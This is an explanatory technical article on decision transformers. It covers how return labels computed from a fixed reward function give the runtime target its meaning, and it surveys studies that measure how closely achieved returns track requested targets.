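# How training-time outcome labels fix the meaning of a return target in decision transformers

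## How a return-conditioned sequence model is trained and run

A decision transformer is a machine-learning model that chooses actions to reach a total score set by its user. It learns from recordings of earlier attempts at a task, each labeled with the score the attempt earned. At runtime, the user enters a score in place of the label, and the model produces the actions that would be typical of a recording with that label. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which is now the best known of the return-conditioned models, which take the desired result as an input.

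### States, actions, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. One of the test tasks in the 2021 paper is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each time step, the robot is in some state, roughly a list of joint angles and speeds, and a controller picks an action, here how hard to drive each joint. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The rule for computing the reward is called the reward function. Someone wrote this rule before any recording began, and for a hopping robot it might give higher rewards for moving forward faster.

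A complete run from start to finish is an episode (many papers say trajectory). Adding up its rewards gives the return. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step $T$:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Suppose an episode has four steps with rewards 2, −1, 3 and 4. Its return is 8, and its returns-to-go are 8, 6, 7 and 4. The return-to-go rises from 6 to 7 because the second step's reward is negative. Each later return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward just earned, and the same subtraction updates the return target at runtime.

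Ordinary reinforcement learning uses these ingredients to look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return. Usually the learner gathers data by trying actions. In the offline version, which Chen and colleagues worked on, it has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more.

### The training loop

The first job is labelling. A program goes through every finished episode and computes the return-to-go at each step. It then writes the episode out as one long sequence, in which every time step $t$ supplies three items in a fixed order: the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, then the state $s_t$, then the action $a_t$. The individual rewards drop out of the sequence, and only their running totals remain.

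The sequence goes into a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Chen and colleagues used a small GPT-style one. Separate input layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of the same size, and the network adds a vector to each one to encode its time step. The transformer processes the last $K$ steps together, which amounts to $3K$ items. $K$ was 20 for Hopper and 30 for most of the Atari video games in the study.

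At each state in the window, the network predicts the action that came next in the recording. A mask blocks its access to anything later in the sequence, so it cannot copy the answer. By design, the return-to-go is the only input that carries information about the future, because it sums rewards that the episode had not yet earned at that point. The network can therefore learn which action usually followed a given state in episodes that went on to earn, for example, 3,000 more.

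The training error measures the difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. It is the mean squared difference for continuous actions, such as joint forces, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among categories, for discrete ones, such as joystick moves. Training consists only of lowering this error by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues could also have trained the network to predict states and returns, but they found no need to. The error gives no extra weight to high rewards, so a low-return episode counts as much as a high-return one and serves as an example of what low-return episodes look like.

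### The runtime loop

To run the finished model, the user supplies a starting state and a target, which takes the place of the first return-to-go. Then:

1. The model predicts an action from the target, the state and whatever history fits in the window.
2. The controller carries out the action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target.
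4. The reduced target and the new state go back into the model, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the target, so a target of 100 becomes 90, 85 and then 87 after rewards of 10, 5 and −2. Bista (2026) describes the remaining target as a "remaining-budget signal" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The program subtracts rewards because the training labels followed the same arithmetic. If it left the target at 100 as rewards came in, the model would soon be working from sequences unlike anything in its training data. Running the model this way requires the reward at runtime as well as during training, so the reward function has to remain part of the system.

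The user enters the target return once, as a single number. For the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues mostly chose targets near expert performance, such as 3,600 for Hopper. For the games Breakout and Pong they used roughly the highest return in the data, and for Qbert and Seaquest about five times that. The model may not achieve the target, and how closely the result matches it varies a good deal from task to task.

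### Short paths from random walks

The paper's example is a route-finding puzzle on a graph with 20 nodes, sparse one-way edges, and one node as the goal. Each action names the node to visit next, and if no edge leads there, the walker stays put. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps still needed to reach the goal. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, generated without aiming for the goal.

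Some of the aimless walks still pass through the goal, and their labels show how quickly they reach it. If three walks leave the same node and reach the goal after two, five and seven steps, the action that began the two-step route is labeled −2. A model that has learned these associations can produce the first action of the short route when the return-to-go in its input is −2, even though most of its training data is aimless walks.

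In this example, though, no user types the −2. Chen and colleagues did not want to assume that anyone knew the length of the shortest path, so they had the network generate the returns-to-go as well as the actions. At each node it assigns a probability to every possible return-to-go, given the walk so far. The program multiplies that by a preference for short paths:

$$P(\hat{R}_t \mid \text{history}) \propto P_{\text{GPT}}(\hat{R}_t \mid \text{history}) \times P_{\text{prior}}(\hat{R}_t)^{10}$$

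The prior gives a path of $k$ steps a weight proportional to $T + 1 - k$, where $T$ is the maximum length, 10. A two-step path has weight 9 and a three-step path weight 8, and raising these weights to the tenth power gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favor of the two-step path. The network's own probability limits this preference for short paths. If no walk from this node reached the goal in two steps, the network should give −2 a probability near zero, which the prior can do little to offset.

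The generated paths were nearly as short as possible and much shorter than the random walks. Many reproduced a stretch of a training walk that happened to be short, but 15.8% appeared in no training walk because the model had joined pieces of different walks into a new route.

The puzzle's set-up is easier than the ordinary runtime loop. The program picks a new, achievable return at every node, so the target can improve if the walk reaches a node with a better continuation than expected. When a user types in the target, the program only subtracts each reward received from it. Chen and colleagues left the prior out of all their other experiments for simplicity, so the puzzle shows what the labels make possible rather than what a user gets by typing a large number.

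### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of giving a model the desired reward as an input was about two years old by then. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed treating rewards as part of the task description instead of predicting them, in the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience can be used to train a model on such a command, because its reward and duration are known afterwards.

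Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built working versions and gave a toy example small enough to do by hand. From state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 2 and leads to $s_1$, while action $a_2$ earns 1 and ends the episode. From $s_1$ the only action, $a_3$, costs 1 and ends the episode. Listing every stretch of experience gives this lookup table:

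| Command | Starting state | First move |
|---|---|---|
| earn 2 in one step | $s_0$ | take $a_1$ |
| earn 1 in one step | $s_0$ | take $a_2$ |
| earn 1 in two steps | $s_0$ | take $a_1$ |
| lose 1 in one step | $s_1$ | take $a_3$ |

A desired return of 1 leads to different actions depending on the time allowed, since $a_1$ followed by $a_3$ also adds up to 1. With more data, several actions may fit the same row. The table then gives each action's share: among all recorded stretches with that starting state, length and return, the proportion that began with that action. In any realistic task most rows would be empty, so a neural network replaces the table and fills them by generalising from similar rows, though the results may be wrong.

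Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They point out that a poor episode is a perfect demonstration of how to earn exactly that return. In both 2019 experiments, the agents gathered their own data, alternating between training and trying out high return targets. The decision transformer dropped the data gathering and used a sequence model with a long memory.

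### Whether the transformer matters

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested how much of this machinery is necessary. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, which means learning to act purely by predicting recorded actions. They replaced the transformer with a two-layer feedforward network with no memory. Its input is the current state and an outcome, which can be any function of the episode, such as a place the agent later reached or the average reward over the remaining time. This small network was competitive with transformers and with more elaborate reinforcement learning methods across simulated locomotion, a robot kitchen, maze navigation and several goal-reaching tasks.

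Emmons and colleagues had to tune the size of the network carefully, and their results were comparatively weak when the data came from random behaviour. The two 2019 teams had found that attaching the target to the state worked badly, so both used layers that multiply the two together to make the target affect the network's output. Emmons and colleagues attached the target to the state and did not need these layers. They suspect that network capacity explains such disagreements, since one network has to represent the behaviour for every possible target, not only the best one.

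Their tasks did not include Atari, where memory does seem to help. When Chen and colleagues cut the window to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The evidence better supports the claim that a model can learn to depend on a target from the labels alone, without a transformer, than the broader claim that the transformer is unnecessary.

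A more recent comparison had similar results. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods and trained several methods on 500 recorded episodes. An RvS network earned 97.0% of the best achievable return, a simplified decision transformer earned 96.3%, and plain imitation of the records, with no target, earned 96.8%. The recorded pricing was already good, so a target could add little. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost entirely random, both target-driven methods dropped to about 86%, while imitation stayed above 95%.

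### Matching a return instead of maximising it

Many ordinary reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, which takes a state and an action and predicts the return that will follow. They then shift the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. A return-conditioned model instead takes a state and a return as input and outputs an action. Srivastava and colleagues therefore judge an agent by how correctly it follows a wide range of commands, including commands for a low return, rather than by expected return, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

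Ordinary reinforcement learning builds the push towards high reward into the policy during training, whereas a decision transformer receives it at runtime, when the user enters a high target return. Given a mediocre target, the same trained network will imitate mediocre episodes. Bista calls the target "a control knob, not a magic guarantee". In games of chance, a high label may also reflect good luck more than good actions, a problem that *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) addresses.

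Setting the return target gives the user a choice that an ordinary trained policy does not offer. But whoever wrote the reward function fixed the target's scale before any episodes were labeled.

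## How training labels give the target number its meaning

The target in a return-conditioned model is a bare number. If a user types 3, the network receives the 3 without a unit and without any description of what to count. The number gets its meaning from the training labels, by an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fits the network to the probability of each action given the state and the label, $P(\text{action} \mid \text{state}, \text{label})$.
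2. One reward function produced all the labels.
3. At runtime the target takes the label's place in the input, and the network stays as it was.
4. So the target selects an amount of that one reward.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the quantity that training minimises as

$$\hat{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau))$$

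Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded episodes and $g(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$. The loss is large when the network gives the recorded action a low probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each action's probability equals the fraction of recordings with that state and return in which the action was taken, as in the lookup table of Srivastava and colleagues.

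Models with continuous actions differ a little because Chen and colleagues trained them with squared error, which is lowest at the average of the recorded actions. If half of the matching episodes steer left around a pillar and half steer right, the average action steers into the pillar. This can be a serious defect, but it doesn't change which reward the label measures.

The premise about the reward function holds because the log contains the output of whatever reward function was running at the time. The network never receives that function's formula.

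At runtime the target enters the network through the same input layer as the labels did during training. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives this arrangement as a formula:

$$\pi_f(a \mid s, h) = \hat{\pi}(a \mid s, f(s,h))$$

Here $h$ is the step number, $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained policy, and $f$ is any rule that supplies a desired return. A user can choose any $f$, but training has already fixed how $\hat{\pi}$ responds to each return it is given.

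Engineers can avoid this conclusion by making one of its premises false, for instance by adding labels from other rewards or an input that describes the reward. But they have to do this before training ends.

### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows where the reward function enters the model's choices. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, meaning how often whoever produced the recordings took action $a$ in state $s$. The probability that a recording in state $s$ shows both action $a$ and return $g$ can be written in two ways:

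$$b(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a) = P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid s,g)$$

Dividing both sides by $P(g \mid s)$ gives the policy that an ideal return-conditioned model learns:

$$P(a \mid s,g) = b(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived this result for return-conditioned models in general. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a version for continuous returns, with probability densities in the fraction.

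The behaviour policy $b(a \mid s)$ is how often each action, good or bad, was taken in state $s$, and it does not involve reward. The term $P(g \mid s,a)$ is how often the action led to a return of $g$, given how the recorded episodes continued. This term depends on the reward function, which determines which episodes earned $g$. The denominator $P(g \mid s)$ is how often that return occurred from this state after any action. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If it is zero, no recorded episode earned the target from this state, and the formula is undefined.

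Conditioning on a target rescales each action's probability under the behaviour policy, so it cannot produce an action that never occurs in the data and can do little to make a rare one more likely. For example, if an action makes up 1% of the recordings and always leads to the target return, while every alternative leads to it half the time, conditioning on the target raises the action's probability to just under 2%.

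*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the case where the label is either success or failure. In one example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recordings choose each equally often. A learner that estimated the success rates would always take the better option, but a model conditioned on success takes it only 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap between the recorded success rate and the best possible one. Russo proves that, in general, conditioning on success limits how far the model moves from the recorded behaviour. To a first approximation, it gives the largest improvement possible within that limit, and the measure of distance penalises shifts towards rare actions especially heavily.

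### Five deliveries and two rewards

Suppose a delivery robot has five episodes in its log. Each starts from the same place, where the robot can take a short corridor, take a long corridor or wait. Reward A is the number of parcels delivered. Reward B is that number minus twice the number of bumps.

| Episode | First move | Parcels | Bumps | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
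| 1 | short corridor | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | short corridor | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | long corridor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | long corridor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer trains one model on the A labels and another on the B labels, using the same states and actions for both. A user then gives each model a return target of 3.

Under A, two episodes have the label 3, and they start down different corridors. The behaviour policy gives each corridor a probability of 2/5, and half of the episodes in each corridor earned 3. The overall frequency of a 3 is 2/5. So the short corridor gets

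$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1/2}{2/5} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and the long corridor gets the same. Under B, no short-corridor episode earned 3, half of the long-corridor ones did, and a 3 occurs in one episode out of five. The long corridor gets

$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1/2}{1/5} = 1$$

The complete list of targets for the two ideal models is short enough to write out:

| Target | Trained on A | Trained on B |
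|---|---|---|
| 4 | short corridor | no such episode |
| 3 | short or long, equally often | long corridor |
| 2 | long corridor | long corridor |
| 1 | no such episode | short corridor |
| 0 | wait | short corridor or wait, equally often |

Episode 3, with three parcels and no bumps, is probably the one most people would want repeated. No A target selects it alone, because episode 2 has the same A label. A user who knew the log well could type 2 and get the long corridor without bumps, but with one fewer parcel. That works only because the two-parcel trip in this log happened to be careful. The B labels are also ambiguous at 0, which is the label for both the busiest and clumsiest trip and doing nothing.

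*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) used the same conditional probability to measure how much an action contributed to a return, as $1 - b(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s,g)$. An action scores zero if it is equally common in episodes with that return and in the data as a whole. For the long corridor and a return of 3, the measure is 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. The robot's movements are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the labels.

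Imitating the episodes that a label marks as successes can also give worse results, by the owner's real standard, than imitating the whole log. Suppose the owner wants a B return of at least 2 but labels an episode a success if it delivered three or more parcels. In the whole log, 40% of first moves are down the long corridor, where both trips met the owner's real standard. Only one of the three labelled successes starts that way, so imitating them lowers the rate of good trips from 40% to 33%. Russo calls such a stand-in label a proxy reward. Imitating its successes helps in a given state if the actions that do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the real objective, and harms if they tend to do worse, as they do in this log.

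### Labels sort episodes into groups

For an ideal model, labels matter only because they group together episodes with the same label. The target determines which group the model imitates. Because the model also receives the state, this grouping applies separately in each state.

Two labelling rules that sort the training episodes into the same groups offer the same choices of behaviour in different units. If every parcel weighs two kilograms, a model trained on kilograms delivered does at a target of 6 what a model trained on parcels delivered does at a target of 3. Labelling each episode with the negative of its parcel count would also work, with a target of −3 in place of 3. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, negating the reward for parcels would produce a robot that avoids making deliveries.

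Some changes to a reward function therefore leave the model's choices unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function preserve various things derived from it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant keeps the episodes in the same order of return, and so keeps the groups the same. Changing the reward for events that can never happen does too. Potential shaping, which gives reward early and takes it back later, also preserves the order if all starting states have the same potential.

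As an example of shaping, suppose the robot earns half a point for picking up a parcel and loses it on delivery, on top of the usual point for the delivery. Over a whole trip the half points cancel, so the episode labels stay the same. While the robot carries a parcel, its return-to-go is half a point lower than it would be without shaping. But the network also receives the state, so it can learn that offset, and the labels still divide the episodes in each state into the same groups.

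Whether the shaping rewards cancel depends on how the episode ends. If time runs out while the robot is carrying a fourth parcel, it keeps half a point and the trip's label becomes 3.5, which puts the trip in a different group from other three-parcel trips. The usual remedy, given in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to make the shaping balance zero in every final state.

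Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change which episodes share a label. Suppose episodes 1, 2 and 3 lasted 20, 10 and 15 steps, and an engineer subtracts 0.1 per step to discourage long episodes. Their A labels go from 4, 3 and 3 to 2, 2 and 1.5, so episode 2 now shares a label with episode 1 instead of episode 3. If the episodes had been equally long, every label would have moved by the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the corresponding point about ordinary reinforcement learning, that a constant shift can change which policy is best unless all episodes from a state have the same length.

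Labels can group episodes more finely or more coarsely than returns do. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (Furuta, Matsuo and Gu, 2021) treats the return as one of many possible labels. The designer picks a feature to record at each step and a way of combining the features over the rest of the episode. Recording the reward and adding it up gives the ordinary decision transformer. Sorting the rewards into a histogram instead distinguishes an episode with steady small rewards from one with a single large reward and the same total. At the extreme, the label encodes the entire remaining episode. The designer makes these choices before training, and they determine what the input will mean.

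Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used coarse labels in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, where they trained a language model to suggest replies to customers. They divided the returns into bins, gave each bin its own token and requested the top bin at runtime. In their experiments, the reward was 1 if an automatic score of similarity to the human agent's actual reply passed 0.6, and 0 otherwise, so the labels split replies into only two groups. Requesting a 1 gets a reply close in meaning to what a human agent said, even if the human's reply was poor.

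Episodes grouped under the same label may also share features that nobody meant the label to indicate. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that in grid-world tasks a decision transformer did better when its target was drawn at random before each episode, for example from a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 5, than when the target was fixed. The paper assumes that a particular target biases the model towards particular goal locations. It did not test that explanation, but the grouping account would predict such a bias if goals in different places tend to produce different returns.

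### How real networks depart from the ideal

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies, one for each target. Real networks fall short of this because many targets have no training examples, so the network has to infer their policies from those of nearby targets.

Chen and colleagues tested how close their decision transformer came to imitating a single group of episodes by comparing it with plain imitation of only the highest-return episodes. Across eight robot data sets, imitating the top tenth scored 56.7 on average and the decision transformer scored 56.1, roughly as one would expect if the model were picking out the high-return group. The results were very different on the Atari games, where they used only 1% of the available data. On Breakout, imitating the top tenth scored 28.5, and imitating all the episodes scored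 138.9, about half the decision transformer's score. With so little data, the best group is too small to learn from alone, and the decision transformer seems to have learned a good deal from episodes outside it.

The target becomes less exact when the model applies what it learned from episodes with one return label to targets with another. Joseph Bloom tested this on a very small scale in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), with a one-layer model that moves around a grid. Reaching the goal square earns close to 1, hitting a wall or a moving obstacle earns −1, and surviving to the end without doing either earns 0. The model's returns matched the target well at −1, 0 and near 1, but between those values the curve of achieved return against target was S-shaped instead of straight. No training episode had a label between −1 and 0, so the network had no examples to match there and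 moved from one learned behaviour to the other.

A policy's behavior is even less predictable when the target is outside the range of returns in the training data. Rawat points out that the training objective does not constrain what a policy does when the target is far above any return in the data.

The target number keeps its single meaning even when a user enters a value between the training labels. If a user types 2.5 into the parcel-trained model, the network will produce some blend, possibly a poor one, of the behaviour it learned for two and three parcels. But the A labels are the same for a three-parcel trip with a bump and one without, so interpolating between labels cannot distinguish the two trips.

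### Low targets and opposite goals

With a target of 0, the A-trained model waits, because that is what the delivery robot did in the zero-parcel episode. It does not do the opposite of delivering parcels, which might be taking them back from customers. A user therefore cannot reverse the reward by setting the target to 0, which would have been a kind of choice between goals.

According to *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), a single model trained with a reward for forward speed can walk at low targets and run at high ones. A low positive target does not correspond to running backwards, which would earn a negative return. A negative target could select that behavior, but only if the training data included episodes of it.

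In some tasks, the goal is the same at every target. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) includes a maze where each step's reward depends on how near the agent is to a goal position. An agent can therefore collect a positive return without reaching the goal, and a lower target means less progress towards it. In the example runs, higher targets produced more direct routes towards the goal.

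Bloom's grid model is a harder case, because its data do include strongly negative episodes. At a target of −1, it avoided the goal and stopped avoiding obstacles, much as an agent seeking the lowest score would. But it kept avoiding walls, which such an agent would have had no reason to do, since hitting a wall would also have earned −1. Bloom traced this largely to how the program encoded the grid, which made a wall directly ahead strongly discourage forward moves whatever the target was.

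With a low target, the model acted more as if it had an opposite goal in Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023). In the task, an agent sees either a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must then turn towards the matching object. Choosing the wrong object earns 0, as does running out of time. The model usually walked to the right object when the target was 0.90, but walked to the wrong one when it was 0.

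There are few other ways to fail in that corridor, so "earn nothing" and "go to the wrong object" mean nearly the same thing. Still, the action probabilities are some evidence that the model imitates failure. Two thirds of the 24,000 training episodes came from an agent whose choices Bloom had made much more random. At a target of 0, the model's probabilities were more spread out, and it gave some probability to pointless actions, such as dropping an object it was not carrying. At 0.90 it gave those actions none. We would expect this from a model that copies low-scoring episodes, including their aimless actions.

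### Swapping the reward at runtime

The runtime loop subtracts rewards from the target, and a user could replace the program that supplies those rewards. If the new program computed rewards with B, would a model trained on parcels make the robot avoid bumps?

The problem starts with the first move, which the model chooses before any reward arrives. With a target of 3, the robot therefore takes the short corridor half the time under either feed. Suppose the robot then delivers one parcel and bumps into something once in one step. Under A the step earns 1, so the target falls from 3 to 2. Under B the step earns 1 − 2 = −1, and subtracting −1 raises the target to 4.

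A target of 4 would be correct for a model trained on B. Its training labels also rise after a penalised bump, so it could have learned how a robot acts when it has points to make up. The model trained on A learned from labels that counted the parcels still to come. For that model, an input of 4 means four more parcels, or five in all. No trip in the log delivered more than four, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the network has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates from the closest example, it will imitate the four-parcel trip, which had more bumps than any other. The user's attempt to penalise bumping could then make the robot hurry and bump into more things.

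The history in the model's window is also wrong after the swap. Successive returns-to-go differ by the reward earned between them, so a model that receives the last 20 returns-to-go effectively receives the recent rewards as well. Parcel counts are never negative, so return-to-go never rises in the A-trained model's data, but it does rise in one sequence after the swap. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make their main guarantee conditional on correctly subtracting the same reward that produced the labels.

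Swapping the feed can still change what the robot does. If the user replaced B with parcels plus twice the bumps, one delivery and one bump would use up the target of 3. The model would then act as the robot did when no more parcels were coming, which might serve as a crude brake. In the formula $\hat{\pi}(a \mid s, f(s,h))$, the user has picked a different $f$, which sets how many more parcels to request at each moment, and bumps affect the robot only through that number.

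Some systems don't subtract the rewards earned so far from a target return. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), the model uses the history so far to predict the distribution of the remaining return, and the operator requests a quantile of that distribution. An operator who enters 0.9 asks for a return near the top of what the model predicts. The operator no longer has to guess a sensible number, but the return is still defined by a reward that the designers chose before training.

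## How far the target controls the return that is achieved

A return target controls the amount of reward if a higher target produces a higher achieved return and the achieved return is close to the target. The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose a robot earns 500 when the user asks for 1,000, and 1,500 when the user asks for 3,000. Its returns correlate perfectly with the targets, but each is half of what the user asked for.

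### Measuring the gap

Target-tracking error is the gap between the return asked for and the return achieved (some papers call it alignment error). To measure it, researchers run a trained model many times at each of several targets. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* uses the average absolute gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right|\,\right]$$

Its seven targets are evenly spaced across the returns in the training data, leaving out the lowest and highest 5%. The lowest target counts as 0 and the highest as 100.

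*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* uses a root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{achieved}_j - \text{target}_j\right)^2}$$

Here each achieved score is an average over 30 runs, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The targets rise in steps of 100 points of return across the benchmark's range, which for Hopper is about −20 to 3,234.

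An error near 29 on either measure is about what a user would get if the target had no effect. A model that always landed on the middle of the seven would miss by 28.6 on average. On the other measure, a model that always scored 50 would have an error of about 28.9, and any other constant score would give a larger error.

### Targets above the data

A target above every recorded return is what Rawat calls "an extrapolation request", since no episodes have that label. The best-known guarantee for return-conditioned models, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved, also gives out at this point. For unlimited training data, it limits how far the model falls short:

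$$\text{target} - \text{expected return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on how often chance changes the outcome of an action. The term $\alpha$ is a lower limit, across starting states, on the probability that a recorded episode earned the target. If chance plays no part and $\alpha$ is above zero, the shortfall is zero. If no recorded episode earned the target, $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is undefined.

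In one set of experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an RvS network given a return absent from its training data fell back on the usual behaviour in that data. This worked well when the usual behaviour led to states from which other recordings reached the goal. When they added recordings that led elsewhere from the start, the network did no better than plain imitation of the best episodes.

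Chen and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in the Atari game Seaquest, where their decision transformer sometimes achieved a higher return than the best episode in its data when they set the target higher. But the model's average score there was 2.5, compared with 100 for a professional player, so the best episode in the data probably had a low return.

Limiting every target to the best return in the data is cautious, but it rules out successes like the one in Seaquest. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested RvS with targets of 0.8 and 1 times the best return in the data and 1 and 2 times the expert return, and no single choice was best for every data set. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps the policy close to the data while still allowing extrapolation. With that penalty, asking for the expert return matched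 or beat the best hand-picked target on three data sets.

A sensible target can also drift out of the training range during an episode, because the program subtracts each reward from it. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) describes a model that clears a path through traffic for emergency vehicles. A dispatcher asks for a high return to favour the vehicle's speed or a low one to spare other traffic. The paper reports that the remaining target left the training range in under 2% of episodes at extreme settings. The road networks were regular grids, and the paper warns that drift may be more common on larger or irregular ones.

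### From the 2021 plots to measured errors

The first evidence on control came from Chen and colleagues, who varied the target over a wide range and plotted the achieved return against it. They found the two "highly correlated" on every task. On Pong, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and Walker, the achieved returns almost matched the targets. The plots for the robot tasks used the benchmark's medium-replay data, which was recorded while an agent was learning, so the labels covered many levels of skill.

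*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* put numbers on the gap and found much weaker control in other kinds of data. Averaging its results over four simulated robots gives these errors for the original model and for the paper's own, called RADT:

| Recorded data | Original decision transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay: an agent while learning | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert: a middling and an expert controller | 17.3 | 8.9 |
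| Medium: a middling controller only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

On medium data, the original model did no better than a model that ignored the target, which had an error of 28.6. One controller produced all of those episodes, so the data contain few distinct levels of skill to choose between. RADT also had lower errors on all four Atari games, although its error on Qbert was still 40.7, down from 184.1.

The paper traces the problem to attention, the mechanism by which each item in a transformer's input gathers information from the others. Each item's weights on the items it draws from sum to 1. In a model trained on medium-replay data from Ant, a four-legged robot, the state used to predict the next action put most of its weight on other states and little on the returns-to-go.

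Attention weights alone are weak evidence of the target's influence, because a small weight on an informative item can still change the output. The robot's behaviour is better evidence. At every target, the remaining return fell in a nearly straight line and finished far below zero, so the robot kept collecting reward at much the same rate after reaching the target.

RADT keeps the returns-to-go out of the main sequence and feeds them in through two other parts. One is an attention layer that can draw only on returns. The other uses each step's return-to-go to rescale and shift the network's internal values for that step's state and action. With both parts, the error on Ant fell to 0.15 of the original decision transformer's. It was 0.19 without the returns-only attention and 0.42 without the rescaling. Removing the rescaling also increased the error more than removing the attention did on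 the other three robots. The rescaling resembles the layers that multiply state and target in the two 2019 systems.

### Using a critic to keep targets in order

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes a different approach. Its model, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a critic, a second network that predicts the return likely to follow an action. During training:

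1. The model predicts an action from the recorded states and returns-to-go.
2. The program adds a random amount $\delta$ to every return-to-go in the window, and the model predicts again.
3. The critic estimates the value of both actions.
4. If the target went up but the estimated value went down, or the reverse, the program adds the size of the difference to the training error.

In symbols, with $Q$ for the first action's value and $Q^{\delta}$ for the second's, the penalty is

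$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} |Q^{\delta} - Q| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,(Q^{\delta} - Q) < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the critic values the action chosen for one target at 2,000. If a higher target leads to an action valued at 1,900, the penalty is 100, but there is no penalty if that action is valued at 2,100. The critic therefore enforces only the order of the actions' values, and the model still has to learn from the recorded labels which return each target stands for.

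Robots performed much worse with a version that also rewarded larger gaps between correctly ordered actions, and Walker's score fell from 95.1 to 14.3. The critic also has to keep learning alongside the model. When the researchers froze it, robots with low targets often fell over in their first few steps and got almost no return, although the user had asked for a modest one.

Across nine data sets, the mean tracking error was 21.39 for the original decision transformer and 9.01 for Q-ALIGN DT. Most of the improvement came from the ordering penalty, which cut the error to 12.76 by itself. The rest came from a small convolution layer that blends neighbouring time steps. RADT tracked the target better than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three Hopper data sets.

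A high score does not show that a method tracks its target well. QT and QCS, two other methods that use a critic to push actions towards high value, scored higher than the original decision transformer but had mean tracking errors of 34.22 and 32.81. The critic does this at every target, including low ones.

The paper found that the original decision transformer barely responded to the target on HalfCheetah. Its error on the medium data was 29.22. A model that scored 42.6 (the score Chen and colleagues reported for that data set) at every target would have nearly the same error, about 29.8. Q-ALIGN DT reduced the error to 12.36.

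The range of targets probably explains much of the apparent conflict between this and the near-match in the 2021 plots. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* measured an error of only 7.2 for the original model, with targets inside the range of the data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measured 30.93 on the same data set, with targets up to expert level. The agent that produced the data stopped learning at roughly a third of the expert's score, so most of the higher targets required the model to extrapolate.

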